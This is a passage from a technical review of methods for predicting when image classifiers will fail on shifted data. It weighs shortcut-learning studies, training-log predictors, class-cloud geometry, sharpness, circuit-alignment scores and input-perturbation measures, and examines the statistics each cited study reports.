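Monin chose runs by their accuracy on the clean images, leaving out those that degraded before step 500 and those that never learned the task. A developer watching a new run can't tell whether it would have been excluded, so a predictor in real use would also be applied to such runs, and its performance on them is unknown. The predictor can't catch fast failures in the first 100 steps, because it does not yet have a full window.

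The score of 0.74 also comes from a set of windows designed so that half were followed by degradation. In practice most windows are not, so a smaller share of warnings would be correct. Monin also acknowledges that none of the perceptron runs stayed sound, so they can't be used to estimate how often the predictor would raise a false alarm on a perceptron.

The warning also comes late. The first possible correct warning precedes the degradation by 200 steps, which is a sixth of a 1,200-step epoch. Developers who log the loss once per epoch, as many do, would usually record no value in that interval.

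The shortcut in these experiments was perfectly reliable, and results can change a great deal when it is slightly less so. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured border that matched the class with a set probability. When the border always matched, accuracy on images without a border was 10.2%, about chance for ten classes. Accuracy rose to 58.5% when the border matched 95% of the time, and to 78.2% when it matched 50% of the time. A network trained with an imperfect shortcut may lose part of its accuracy gradually, with no sudden collapse to predict. Monin lists imperfect shortcuts as an open question.

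Monin also had to know what the shortcut was in order to make the clean images. A developer with the same knowledge could test each checkpoint on clean images and wouldn't need a forecast based on source data. The predictor would be most valuable for shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but no experiment has yet tested whether a predictor fitted on known shortcuts works on unknown ones.

### Easy features and shallow layers

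Research on how networks learn shortcuts gives some reason to expect warning signs in the training record. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the *core features*, the features that actually determine the label.

*Prediction depth* measures how easy an image is for a network to classify. The calculation takes the network's internal features for the image at each layer, finds the training images with the most similar features, and predicts a label by a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer after which the vote no longer changes. For an image with a low prediction depth, the network needs only its first few layers.

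Murali and colleagues tested the idea on images made of two pictures, one above the other, each of which predicted the label perfectly during training. At test time, they blanked out the upper picture to see whether the network had learned anything from the lower one. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths for networks trained on that kind of picture alone.

| Upper picture (shortcut) | Lower picture (core) | Accuracy with both | Accuracy without the upper picture |
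|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.8% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 99.97% | 50.5% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.8% |

Accuracy with both pictures was about 99% or higher in every row, so ordinary accuracy could not have revealed the failures. The networks ignored the upper picture when it was the harder one but relied on it when it was easier, and in two of the three easier cases they fell to chance without it. The last row is closest to Monin's task because a patch in the corner reveals the label. It is also the only row where results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs.

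The shortcut can show up in the prediction depths early in training. Murali and colleagues trained a 121-layer network to recognize a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray and serves as a shortcut. After one epoch, the images' prediction depths already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, and these peaks hardly changed afterwards. Maps of the image regions that influenced those layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's ROC-AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without one.

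Murali and colleagues found that the suspicious peak appeared within two epochs on all the shortcut datasets they examined, but they give no false alarm rate. A low prediction depth is suspicious only if the task ought to be hard, because easy tasks such as classifying plain digits also produce a low depth. The method therefore depends on a person to judge how hard the task is and then check what the early layers respond to.

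Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that no single block of layers accounted for all of the damage from a shortcut, which complicates the focus on shallow layers. They trained networks on clean images while training some layers separately on images with the shortcut, or the reverse. They then compared errors on clean images to estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the damage. Shallow layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while deeper layers mostly lost core features.

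In fine-tuned networks, the dataset and the architecture accounted for 87% of the variation in where the shortcut was encoded. An alarm that monitors particular layers would therefore probably need adjusting for each combination of dataset and architecture.

### When the shortcut slows other learning

A shortcut can also affect the pace of training. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied networks that could learn a simple shortcut and a more complex core feature. The core feature always gave the right label, and the shortcut agreed with it in a fraction λ of the training examples.

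They show that once part of the network has learned the shortcut, the rest learns the core feature more slowly. With the usual loss for two labels, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. If a network uses only the shortcut and is well calibrated, that probability is 1 − λ when the shortcut is right and λ when it is wrong. The average is

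λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without a useful shortcut, the network starts by giving each label a probability of one half. Dividing by one half gives the fraction of the push towards the core feature that remains, 4λ(1 − λ). This is 36% when the shortcut is right 90% of the time, 4% when it is right 99% of the time, and zero when it is always right.

The pixel always matches the label in the training data, so nothing there pushes Monin's networks back towards the digits once they rely on it. This could explain why clean accuracy does not recover, but not why it falls in the first place. The loss of core features that Tsoy and Konstantinov measured in deeper layers is a better candidate for explaining the fall, although they studied much larger networks.

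In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, simpler shortcuts slowed learning of the core feature more, and reliable ones mattered most above a certain threshold. With unlimited training data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99, but they usually kept the shortcut too, in a largely separate group of units. Slow progress after rapid early gains might therefore be a warning sign, but it could also just mean the task is hard.

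Networks also do not always learn the shortcut first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes the expected order in coloured digits, where the network learns the colour quickly and the digit becomes dominant later. But Qiu and colleagues also built tasks in which a network learns both features gradually and at the same time. They tried two methods that use an early checkpoint to find the training examples where the shortcut is wrong. The overlap between the examples found and those where the shortcut was actually wrong (the number in both divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5, and training more on the examples found did not help.

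In many of Monin's runs, clean accuracy at first rose along with source accuracy, so the network must have learned something about the digits before it came to depend on the pixel. This is the reverse of the usual order, in which networks learn easy shortcuts first. The usual order fits the fast failures that Monin excluded better than the later collapses in the main experiment. One corner pixel may have little influence on a network at the start of training, even though it is a very easy feature once the filters respond to it.

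### Individual examples and weight norms

When a shortcut is imperfect, some training examples contradict it, and tracking each example's progress during training can help find them. In *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, Adila and Kang (2021) tracked the probability that a language model gave to the right label of each example over training. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was to say yes if the two share many words. Training examples that contradicted this shortcut tended to stay hard or ambiguous. In the out-of-distribution data, examples that supported it stayed hard. Adila and Kang describe these patterns but do not use them to predict failure.

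*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that exceptions to a shortcut can also be identified at the end of training. On the Waterbirds images, giving these examples more weight in a second training run raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Such methods identify examples rather than failing networks, and Monin's data contains no exceptions because the pixel always indicates the correct label. Monin's record also averages confidence over each batch, so a few exceptions would hardly affect it.

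Truong and Truong suggest tracking the size of a network's weights to tell when it is giving up a shortcut. In their theory, relying on a shortcut takes larger weights than using the core features, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until the network switches to the core features. They propose watching the last layer, whose norm fell 45% from its peak in one experiment, compared with 31% for the first layer.

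The evidence for this theory is weak. It predicts that the delay before the switch is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, but this prediction failed on CIFAR-10. On Waterbirds, the weights grew and shrank as expected but the network did not switch features, so a developer watching the weights would have been misled. The argument is also inconsistent, since it defines shortcut solutions as having the larger norm but assumes they have the smaller norm when explaining why networks find them first.

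### Fisher information and sharpness

Another group of signals measures how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights. One is the trace of the *Fisher information*,

tr(F) = average over inputs x of E[‖∇_w log p_w(ŷ|x)‖²],

where w is the list of weights and ŷ is a label drawn at random from the network's own prediction for x. It is large if small changes in the weights would change the predictions a lot. *Sharpness* measures how much the training loss rises when the weights are shifted slightly, either in random directions or in the worst direction within a small distance.

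Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used these measures to time a change in the training procedure. The procedure, *gradual unfreezing*, starts by training only the last block of layers and adds the block below it every k steps until the whole network is training. A well-chosen k improves accuracy on shifted data, but too large a k lowers accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

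Early in training, Fisher information and sharpness change rapidly and then settle. Liu and Gurevych wrote a simple algorithm that detects when these measures settle and uses that step as k. The table shows results on shifted data with k chosen using Fisher information.

| Training data and shift | Standard training | Gradual unfreezing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, corrupted images | 33.4% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 72.4% | 73.6% |
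| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 45.1% | 45.8% |
| DomainNet, other styles of picture | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| English inference, other languages | 71.8% | 72.5% |

The gain on MNIST is large, but repeated runs there had a standard deviation of more than 10 points. The other gains are between 0.6 and 2.6 points. On the first three datasets, accuracy on familiar images fell by at most 0.3 points.

Most of this improvement could come from gradual unfreezing itself, however the timing is chosen. Liu and Gurevych therefore compared the chosen k with ten random values for each dataset. On the three datasets with corrupted images, the k chosen by Fisher information beat the random values in 83% of comparisons, and the k chosen by either kind of sharpness beat them in 60%. With 30 comparisons, 60% is 18 wins, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 18% of the time. Fisher information also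 beat random timing in 80% of the comparisons for language shifts and 90% for DomainNet.

A signal can be good for timing an intervention without predicting which networks will fail. The measures stabilize in both good and bad runs. The win rate compares settings of k for the same kind of network, so it does not measure whether networks with higher Fisher information do better or worse on shifted data. The algorithm also does not estimate the finished network's accuracy.

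The level of these measures can even be misleading. Many researchers associate low sharpness with good generalization, but gradual unfreezing raised sharpness early in training in networks that started from random weights, and those networks did better on shifted data. Liu and Gurevych say that the measures may not directly predict OOD accuracy. One could test this by logging the measures over many runs of the same training procedure, without intervening, and checking whether they predict differences in OOD accuracy that ID accuracy does not explain.

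## Warning signals measured on a trained network

A developer who downloads a trained network usually gets only the final weights, without a training record. In principle the developer doesn't need the record, because a network's accuracy on any dataset depends only on its weights and the data. The hard part is finding a number that the developer can compute from the weights and source data and that tracks accuracy on other data.

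### Class clouds in the last feature layer

When a network processes all the cat pictures in the source data, their feature vectors in its second-to-last layer form a cloud of points, and the dog pictures form another. Chou and colleagues base their main markers on the shape of these clouds.

They start with how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Suppose someone projects the features onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and checks whether a flat boundary still divides the classes. The *critical dimension*, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. Clouds that are far apart and compact survive projection to very few dimensions, so a low N_crit means that the classes are easy to separate. For P classes,

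N_crit = P·D_eff / (Ψ_eff·(1 + 1/R_eff²)).

- The *effective dimension*, D_eff, is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds vary, counting only variation that matters for separating them.
- The *effective radius*, R_eff, is the size of that variation relative to the cloud's centre.
- The *effective utility*, Ψ_eff, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how efficiently the network has compressed the clouds. It approaches zero if the network squeezes each class into a single point.

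With two classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N_crit is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving the dimension to 5 also halves N_crit.

These quantities give some points in a cloud more weight than others. For each of many random directions, the theory identifies the points that matter most for separating the clouds. Similarly, the boundary of a support vector machine, a linear classifier, depends only on the examples nearest to it. A simpler measure of dimension, the *participation ratio*, weights all points equally. If λ_i is the variance of a cloud along its i-th main direction, the participation ratio is (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i². It equals 3 for a cloud that varies equally in three directions, and about 1.2 for one with variances of 9 and 1.

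According to the formula, a smaller effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues find that it also predicts worse accuracy on new classes, which they attribute to the network becoming too specialized. To tell cats from dogs, a network can discard most of what distinguishes one cat from another, but a later task might need those details. A low utility also suggests overspecialization, because it means the network compressed the classes more than it needed to.

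### Networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues tested the markers on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For each pairing of architecture and optimizer, they did 48 runs, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. The optimizers were SGD (the basic form of gradient descent) and AdamW (which adjusts the step size for each weight). All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They measured OOD accuracy as the accuracy of a linear probe on the CIFAR-100 classes.

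The table gives correlations with OOD accuracy for five architectures, taken from Chou and colleagues' conference slides. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

| Network and optimizer | ID test accuracy | Participation ratio | Effective dimension | Effective utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
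| MobileNet, SGD | −0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SGD | −0.53 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121, SGD | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| MobileNet, AdamW | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet-121, AdamW | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

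These positive correlations agree with the paper, in which smaller values of dimension and utility indicate failure, although one sentence on the slides states that larger values do.

Effective dimension and utility were positively correlated with OOD accuracy in every row. The correlations remained positive for other sizes of ResNet and VGG, and when ImageNet classes replaced CIFAR-100 classes. The participation ratio did about as well except on VGG-19 and EfficientNet-B0 with AdamW.

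Chou and colleagues describe ID accuracy as a weak and inconsistent predictor. "Inconsistent" is more accurate than "weak", because for VGG-19 with SGD its correlation with OOD accuracy was −0.96, stronger than that of any marker. Preferring networks with lower ID accuracy would have ranked that sweep almost perfectly, but it would have been wrong with AdamW, and a developer without OOD results could not tell when to do it. The markers' advantage is that the direction of their relationship with OOD accuracy did not change.

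The training settings might explain much of this success. The 48 runs in each row cover 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and these settings could affect both the shape of the clouds and the usefulness of the features. A developer already knows the settings, so a fair test, as with Baker's forecasts of final accuracy, would first predict OOD accuracy from the settings alone and then measure how much the markers improve the prediction. Chou and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't report correlations among runs that differ only by seed, where a developer has no other information to predict from.

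The markers also failed on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a different kind of shift in which the classes stay the same and the network needs no probe. ID test accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy there, although it did not always work, and the geometric patterns differed from one corruption to another. The markers are therefore evidence about how well a network's features can be reused for new classes, but not yet about whether a tumour classifier will keep working at a new hospital.

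### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

The software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights for many ImageNet networks. The second set, v2, has higher ImageNet accuracy, so most people would choose it. Chou and colleagues tested on 20 of these architectures whether they could use the markers to pick the set with better features for nine other datasets: pets, flowers, food, wild species, scenes, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions. To determine which set was better, they trained a linear probe on each dataset.

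The rule favours the weights with the higher effective dimension and utility, but only if both differences exceed the combined standard errors of the estimates. Otherwise it favours neither. The reported hit rate is 73.02% (92 of 126 comparisons), compared with 37.22% for in-distribution accuracy.

The two percentages have different denominators. The paper's text mentions verdicts on 15 architectures, which would give 135 comparisons across the nine datasets, but its table contains 14, which gives 126. The slides include the missing network, a ResNeXt on which the markers were right for five datasets. Adding it brings the total to 97 correct verdicts out of 135, or 71.9%. The figure for ID accuracy equals 67 of 180, so it seems to cover all 20 architectures, including those on which the markers gave no verdict.

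The table below shows how many of the same 126 comparisons each method got right, based on the accuracies that Chou and colleagues list. The last column gives the result for a rule that always picks v1. One comparison is a tie, which counts as wrong for every method.

| Networks | Comparisons | Markers | ID accuracy | Always v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (11) | 99 | 80 (81%) | 26 (26%) | 73 (74%) |
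| Vision transformers (3) | 27 | 12 (44%) | 14 (52%) | 12 (44%) |
| All (14) | 126 | 92 (73%) | 40 (32%) | 85 (67%) |

In-distribution accuracy was a poor signal for the convolutional networks, and choosing a model by it could mean doing much worse on other datasets. For one of them, a RegNet, v2 was 2.6 points better on ImageNet but 13.5 points worse on cars and 17.4 worse on aircraft.

The markers, however, barely improved on always choosing v1. They favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, so the whole difference between 92 and 85 comes from the fourteenth, a Wide ResNet, where they favoured v2 and were right on eight of nine datasets. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one network.

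The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, and many v2 weights came from updated training recipes with more data augmentation or with label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers. If one such recipe both compresses the classes and makes the features less reusable, every network trained with it will show the same pattern, and ten of those networks would provide little more evidence than one.

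The hit rate also depended on the new task. For the ten convolutional networks where the markers favoured v1, the markers were right every time on flowers, food, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, but only twice on pets. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so recognizing pets is close to the original task, and better ImageNet accuracy may carry over. The markers were also right for only five of the ten networks on scenes, which closeness to the original task does not explain.

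Other markers did about as well as effective dimension and utility. Chou and colleagues tried the participation ratio, the average distance between points within a class and two more measures of compression, alone and in pairs. Hit rates ranged from 62% to 76%. Small differences between these rates mean little, because each marker produces its own set of predictions.

### Why the transformers were different

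For the three vision transformers, Chou and colleagues instead compared two sets of weights that PyTorch labels "linear" and "end-to-end". Both come from pretraining on social-media pictures, with hashtags as labels. For the "linear" weights, used as v1, the pretrained features were frozen and only a linear classifier on top of them was trained on ImageNet. For the "end-to-end" weights, used as v2, the whole network was trained further on ImageNet.

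ImageNet therefore did not shape the v1 features. A lower effective dimension in v2 may reflect fine-tuning towards ImageNet classes, as the theory of specialization suggests, but the network can also learn details during fine-tuning that training on hashtags did not reward. On the largest transformer, v2 was better on seven of the nine datasets, by as much as 10 points on wild species. The markers were right seven times on the smallest transformer, four times on the middle one and once on the largest.

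Three networks are too few to show that the markers fail on transformers in general. The result might also depend on the choice of layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* reports that in pretrained vision transformers, the shift between pretraining data and new data is the main reason features get worse in deeper layers. A marker and a probe that both use the last layer may therefore miss better features in earlier layers.

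The linear probe also exaggerates the practical difference between the two sets of weights, v1 and v2. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars, both sets reached similar final accuracies, though v1 sometimes learned faster at first. A developer who plans to fine-tune the whole network therefore has less reason to care which set scores better on the markers.

### Sharpness and the size of the weights

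Sharpness measures are a much older idea. As described earlier, sharpness early in training can help to time a change in the training procedure, but the results on finished networks have so far been poor.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, included sharpness in a comparison on vision transformers. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained each network on one style and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 tasks across the four styles. The networks varied in training settings and starting weights, which were either random or came from one of five kinds of pretraining.

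The table averages the results reported for the 12 tasks in the supplement to *Inside-Out*. R squared measures how well a line fits the known OOD accuracies. Peng and colleagues propose three versions of a measure called Dependency Depth Bias.

| Measure | Target data needed | Average R squared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | None | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Sharpness | None | 0.05 | 0.07 |
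| Average thresholded confidence | Unlabelled | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Dependency Depth Bias, global | Unlabelled | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Dependency Depth Bias, deep | Unlabelled | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Dependency Depth Bias, output | Unlabelled | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Sharpness was nearly useless for predicting OOD accuracy in this collection, even though any measure that detected strong pretraining would have correlated well with OOD accuracy. Networks with random starting weights averaged 48% accuracy on familiar pictures and 20% on the other styles. Those that started from one of the four stronger kinds of pretraining averaged 91% to 97% on familiar pictures and 66% to 70% on the other styles.

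The same gap makes ID accuracy look like a better predictor of OOD accuracy than it is. Within the four strong groups, it predicted OOD accuracy poorly. Networks pretrained on the largest version of ImageNet had the highest ID accuracy, 96.6%, and an OOD accuracy of 67.7%. Those pretrained by matching pictures to captions had lower ID accuracies, 91% to 92%, but slightly higher OOD accuracies, 69.3% and 69.5%.

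In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared more source-only measures on 48 networks that combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization. For each test, they trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and measured accuracy on the one left out. Office-Home has pictures of household and office objects in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles. The table gives each measure's Spearman rank correlation with OOD accuracy.

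| Source-only measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on source validation data | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| PAC-Bayes measure (tolerance of noise in the weights) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Path norm (size of the weights along all routes through the network) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gradient noise | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
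| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The measures below validation accuracy come from research on the gap between training accuracy and ordinary test accuracy. None of them predicts OOD accuracy nearly as well as validation accuracy does. Several resemble quantities often recorded during training, such as weight size and gradient noise. A measure with a low correlation could still improve predictions when combined with validation accuracy, but Banerjee and colleagues do not report results for combinations.

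Scores computed before training have a similar problem. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) tested scores that rank vision transformer architectures without training them, and found that these scores predicted OOD accuracy much less well than in-distribution accuracy.

### Comparing the circuits a network uses

The *circuit alignment score* of Banerjee and colleagues, at the top of the table, is the only measure that beats validation accuracy. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's units and connections that accounts for most of a particular behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues extract one circuit for each class in each source domain, such as one for recognizing dogs in photographs and another for recognizing dogs in sketches.

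They then measure the similarity of two circuits on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing their units and connections. Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. The score for a pair of domains is

(average of S_ii) − (average of S_ij for i ≠ j).

The score is high if the network uses similar circuits for the same class in both domains and different circuits for different classes. Suppose the dog circuits have a similarity of 0.9 across two domains and the horse circuits 0.7, while the two dog–horse comparisons give 0.3 and 0.1. The score for this pair of domains is the difference between the two averages, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The network's score is the average over pairs of source domains.

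The measure needs no target data, but it needs source data from several domains. With only one source domain, its rank correlation with OOD accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the dataset and the method of comparing circuits. Camelyon17 would provide the several domains because its training data come from several hospitals, but Monin's digit images have only one source domain.

Using several domains also does not help if they all contain the same shortcut. If every training hospital's scans had the same misleading mark, a network could rely on that mark through the same circuit everywhere and get a high score, but it would still fail at a hospital without the mark.

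Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking of networks by this score becomes correct as the number of source domains grows. The proof covers the random error from seeing only a sample of domains, but it assumes that a network with higher OOD accuracy also has a higher true score. This assumption is the main point open to question. The evidence for it comes from the experiments, which show only that it roughly held in this collection of networks, with three to five source domains.

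The training method, which a developer knows without extracting a circuit, explains part of the correlation on PACS. Networks trained in the standard way clustered at low scores and low OOD accuracies, while those trained by a method designed to find features that work in every domain clustered at high ones. Among networks trained by the same method, rank correlations were still between 0.89 and 0.96. But those networks differed in architecture and regularization, so the result doesn't show whether the score can separate runs that differ only by seed. The significance tests are also weak because they used 10 random permutations, too few to produce a p-value much below 0.1.

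Peng and colleagues also use circuits, but their method needs unlabelled target data. They report that Dependency Depth Bias, a measure for choosing between networks before deployment, improves the correlation with OOD accuracy by 13.4% on average over existing measures. On the PACS tasks above, the gain over ID accuracy was mostly in how closely the points followed a line. The ranking of the networks hardly improved, from 0.88 to at most 0.90, even though the measure uses target images.

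Their second measure, the *Circuit Shift Score*, is for monitoring one network after deployment. It measures how much the circuit the network uses on new data differs from the one it uses on source data. One version keeps the strongest connections in each circuit and calculates the share that appear in only one of the two. If each circuit has 100 connections and 60 appear in both, there are 140 distinct connections, 80 of them in only one circuit, so the distance is 80/140 = 0.57. Peng and colleagues set an alarm threshold using source images artificially altered with fog, blur, noise or a changed style. They report a 34.1% improvement in correlation over existing measures.

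The Circuit Shift Score predicts which datasets a given network will do badly on, rather than comparing networks. To get enough datasets, Peng and colleagues split Camelyon17 by tissue slide and tested one network on 34 slides. This lets them detect differences between patients that would be lost in an average over a whole hospital.

All these measures depend on finding the right circuit. Peng and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits by how far each circuit's behaviour departed from the full network's. On ImageNet, the best method scored 0.10, the worst 0.59 and a random circuit 0.73, where lower is better. On a small transformer trained on coloured digits, two methods did slightly or clearly worse than a random circuit. A change in one of these measures could therefore come from the extraction method as well as from the network.

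*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* deals with a narrower shift, in which a network meets new combinations of familiar parts. It measures, on training data, how consistently a network's internal features respond when one part of the input changes. It then proves that high consistency limits how much performance drops on new combinations. This guarantee is possible because the parts themselves stay the same, so it would not cover shifts such as data from a new hospital or an image with a missing pixel.

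### Answers that survive small changes to the input

A developer can also test a network using only its inputs and outputs. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) alter each input slightly and check whether the network's answer stays the same. In later work, this measure is called *neighbourhood invariance*.

One warning signal is how consistently a network classifies altered copies of the same input. The test uses ten copies of each input x, altered by, for example, erasing a random patch of an image or rewording a sentence. The score μ(x) is the share of copies that receive the most common answer. If the network calls eight copies "cat" and two "dog", the score is 0.8. The network's overall score is the average of μ(x) over a dataset. The calculation doesn't require labels or access to the network's weights.

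Ng and colleagues evaluated 3,222 networks on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The tasks were classifying images, predicting the star rating of product reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The reviews come from ten product categories, so a network trained on one can be tested on the other nine. They mislabelled some training examples for many of the language networks to get a wide enough range of out-of-distribution accuracies. They report that their measure beat the alternatives in every combination of experiment and evaluation metric except one.

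Ng and colleagues calculate the score on the unlabelled target inputs, although they present it as a property of the network. The score should therefore be compared with average thresholded confidence and agreement-on-the-line, not with the source-only markers. To predict accuracy from the score, they also fit a line to other networks' scores and accuracies on the same target, which requires target labels.

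A developer can compute the same score on source data, but experiments on target inputs don't show whether it would still predict OOD accuracy.

A network's answers can also be stable but wrong. Suppose a network relies entirely on the corner pixel in Monin's digit images. Clean images lack that pixel, so the network may give the same answer for all of them and for every altered copy. It would then score a perfect 1.0 with an accuracy of about 50%. The measure can catch networks whose answers depend on incidental details, but it also gives high scores to networks that ignore the relevant ones.

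### What the history of a marker could add

A network's weights already determine its current OOD accuracy, so a training record can't add any information about it. The record may still be useful in practice, because nobody knows exactly what to compute from the weights, and a loss curve is much easier to read than a circuit. The direction of change matters more for predicting a future fall in accuracy. Monin's predictor, for example, did clearly better with a summary of recent steps than with the latest values alone.

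Tracking the geometric markers during training would help for another reason. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and poor OOD accuracy, so a simple threshold on dimension would rate a network that has learned nothing as robust. A falling dimension can mean that the network is learning the classes early in training, but later it can mean that the network is discarding details it might need on other data. A single measurement isn't enough to distinguish these cases without at least the network's ID accuracy.

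A developer with checkpoints could compare runs at the same ID accuracy, or look for a dimension that keeps falling after ID accuracy has levelled off. Chou and colleagues suggest that the markers might help decide when to stop training. The fall in dimension would be an early warning only if it came before the network lost useful features, and their evidence doesn't show whether it does, because it comes from finished networks.

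Banerjee and colleagues tracked their score during training in two cases. For a vision transformer trained to find features common to all domains, circuit alignment and OOD accuracy rose together. For a simple perceptron trained in the standard way, both measures levelled off at low values. The score could therefore help in choosing a checkpoint, but these cases don't show whether it can warn of a drop in OOD accuracy, because neither network had good OOD accuracy and then lost it.

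The geometric markers are easier to follow over time than the circuit markers. For each ImageNet network, Chou and colleagues sampled two classes and 50 feature vectors per class, and repeated this 100 times, while the circuit method requires extra training on the source data before it can extract anything. Both methods work on saved checkpoints, so a laboratory that kept them could compute a marker's history for runs that have already ended, including runs whose networks later failed on new data.

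## Using a predictor on an architecture it has not seen

A predictor fitted to a laboratory's past runs covers only the architectures in those runs. A forecast would be most useful for a new architecture because it has the fewest past runs, but for the same reason the predictor has the least data about it. Monin's warning signals transferred unevenly from convolutional networks to perceptrons, with scores ranging from 0.38 to 0.65, but that test included only 49 perceptron runs. Larger studies have looked at easier targets, such as final ID accuracy. Even for these targets, an almost perfect predictor can become unreliable when the architecture changes.

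### Forecasts within one architecture and dataset

Naik and colleagues trained 23,788 image classifiers to test how well a run's outcome can be predicted from its first few epochs. They used three architectures: a compact convolutional network (here "small CNN"), a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers, and ResNet-18. They trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, with about 4,000 runs for each of the six combinations. A run lasted 15 epochs unless its loss diverged. Within a combination, the runs differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether they used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network.

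The researchers drew a first set of runs from a broad range of settings and used it to estimate which settings tend to fail. They then drew about half of the second set from near the boundary between success and failure, because prediction would be easy if most settings were obviously good or bad. A run failed if its loss diverged or its final accuracy was below a fixed threshold, such as 45% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At least a third of the runs in every combination failed.

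The predictor is a set of gradient-boosted trees, meaning many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Its inputs are the four hyperparameters, the single reading of inactive units, and ten summaries of each logged quantity over five epochs, such as its latest value and slope. The researchers set aside 20% of the settings at the start and used them once, at the end, for these results:

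| Dataset and architecture | R squared, final accuracy | Mean error (points) | ROC-AUC, above the median | ROC-AUC, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.964 | 3.23 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | 0.956 | 3.47 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 0.990 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.923 | 3.83 | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN | 0.948 | 2.89 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
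| Fashion-MNIST, perceptron | 0.982 | 1.61 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

After a single epoch, R squared was already between 0.84 and 0.97.

These scores are high partly because the runs differed so much. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, always guessing the mean accuracy would be off by 26.9 points on average. Naik and colleagues also point out that sampling near the boundary probably put many test settings close to settings used for fitting. They never trained any setting with more than one seed, so the study doesn't show whether early logs can distinguish runs that differ only by seed.

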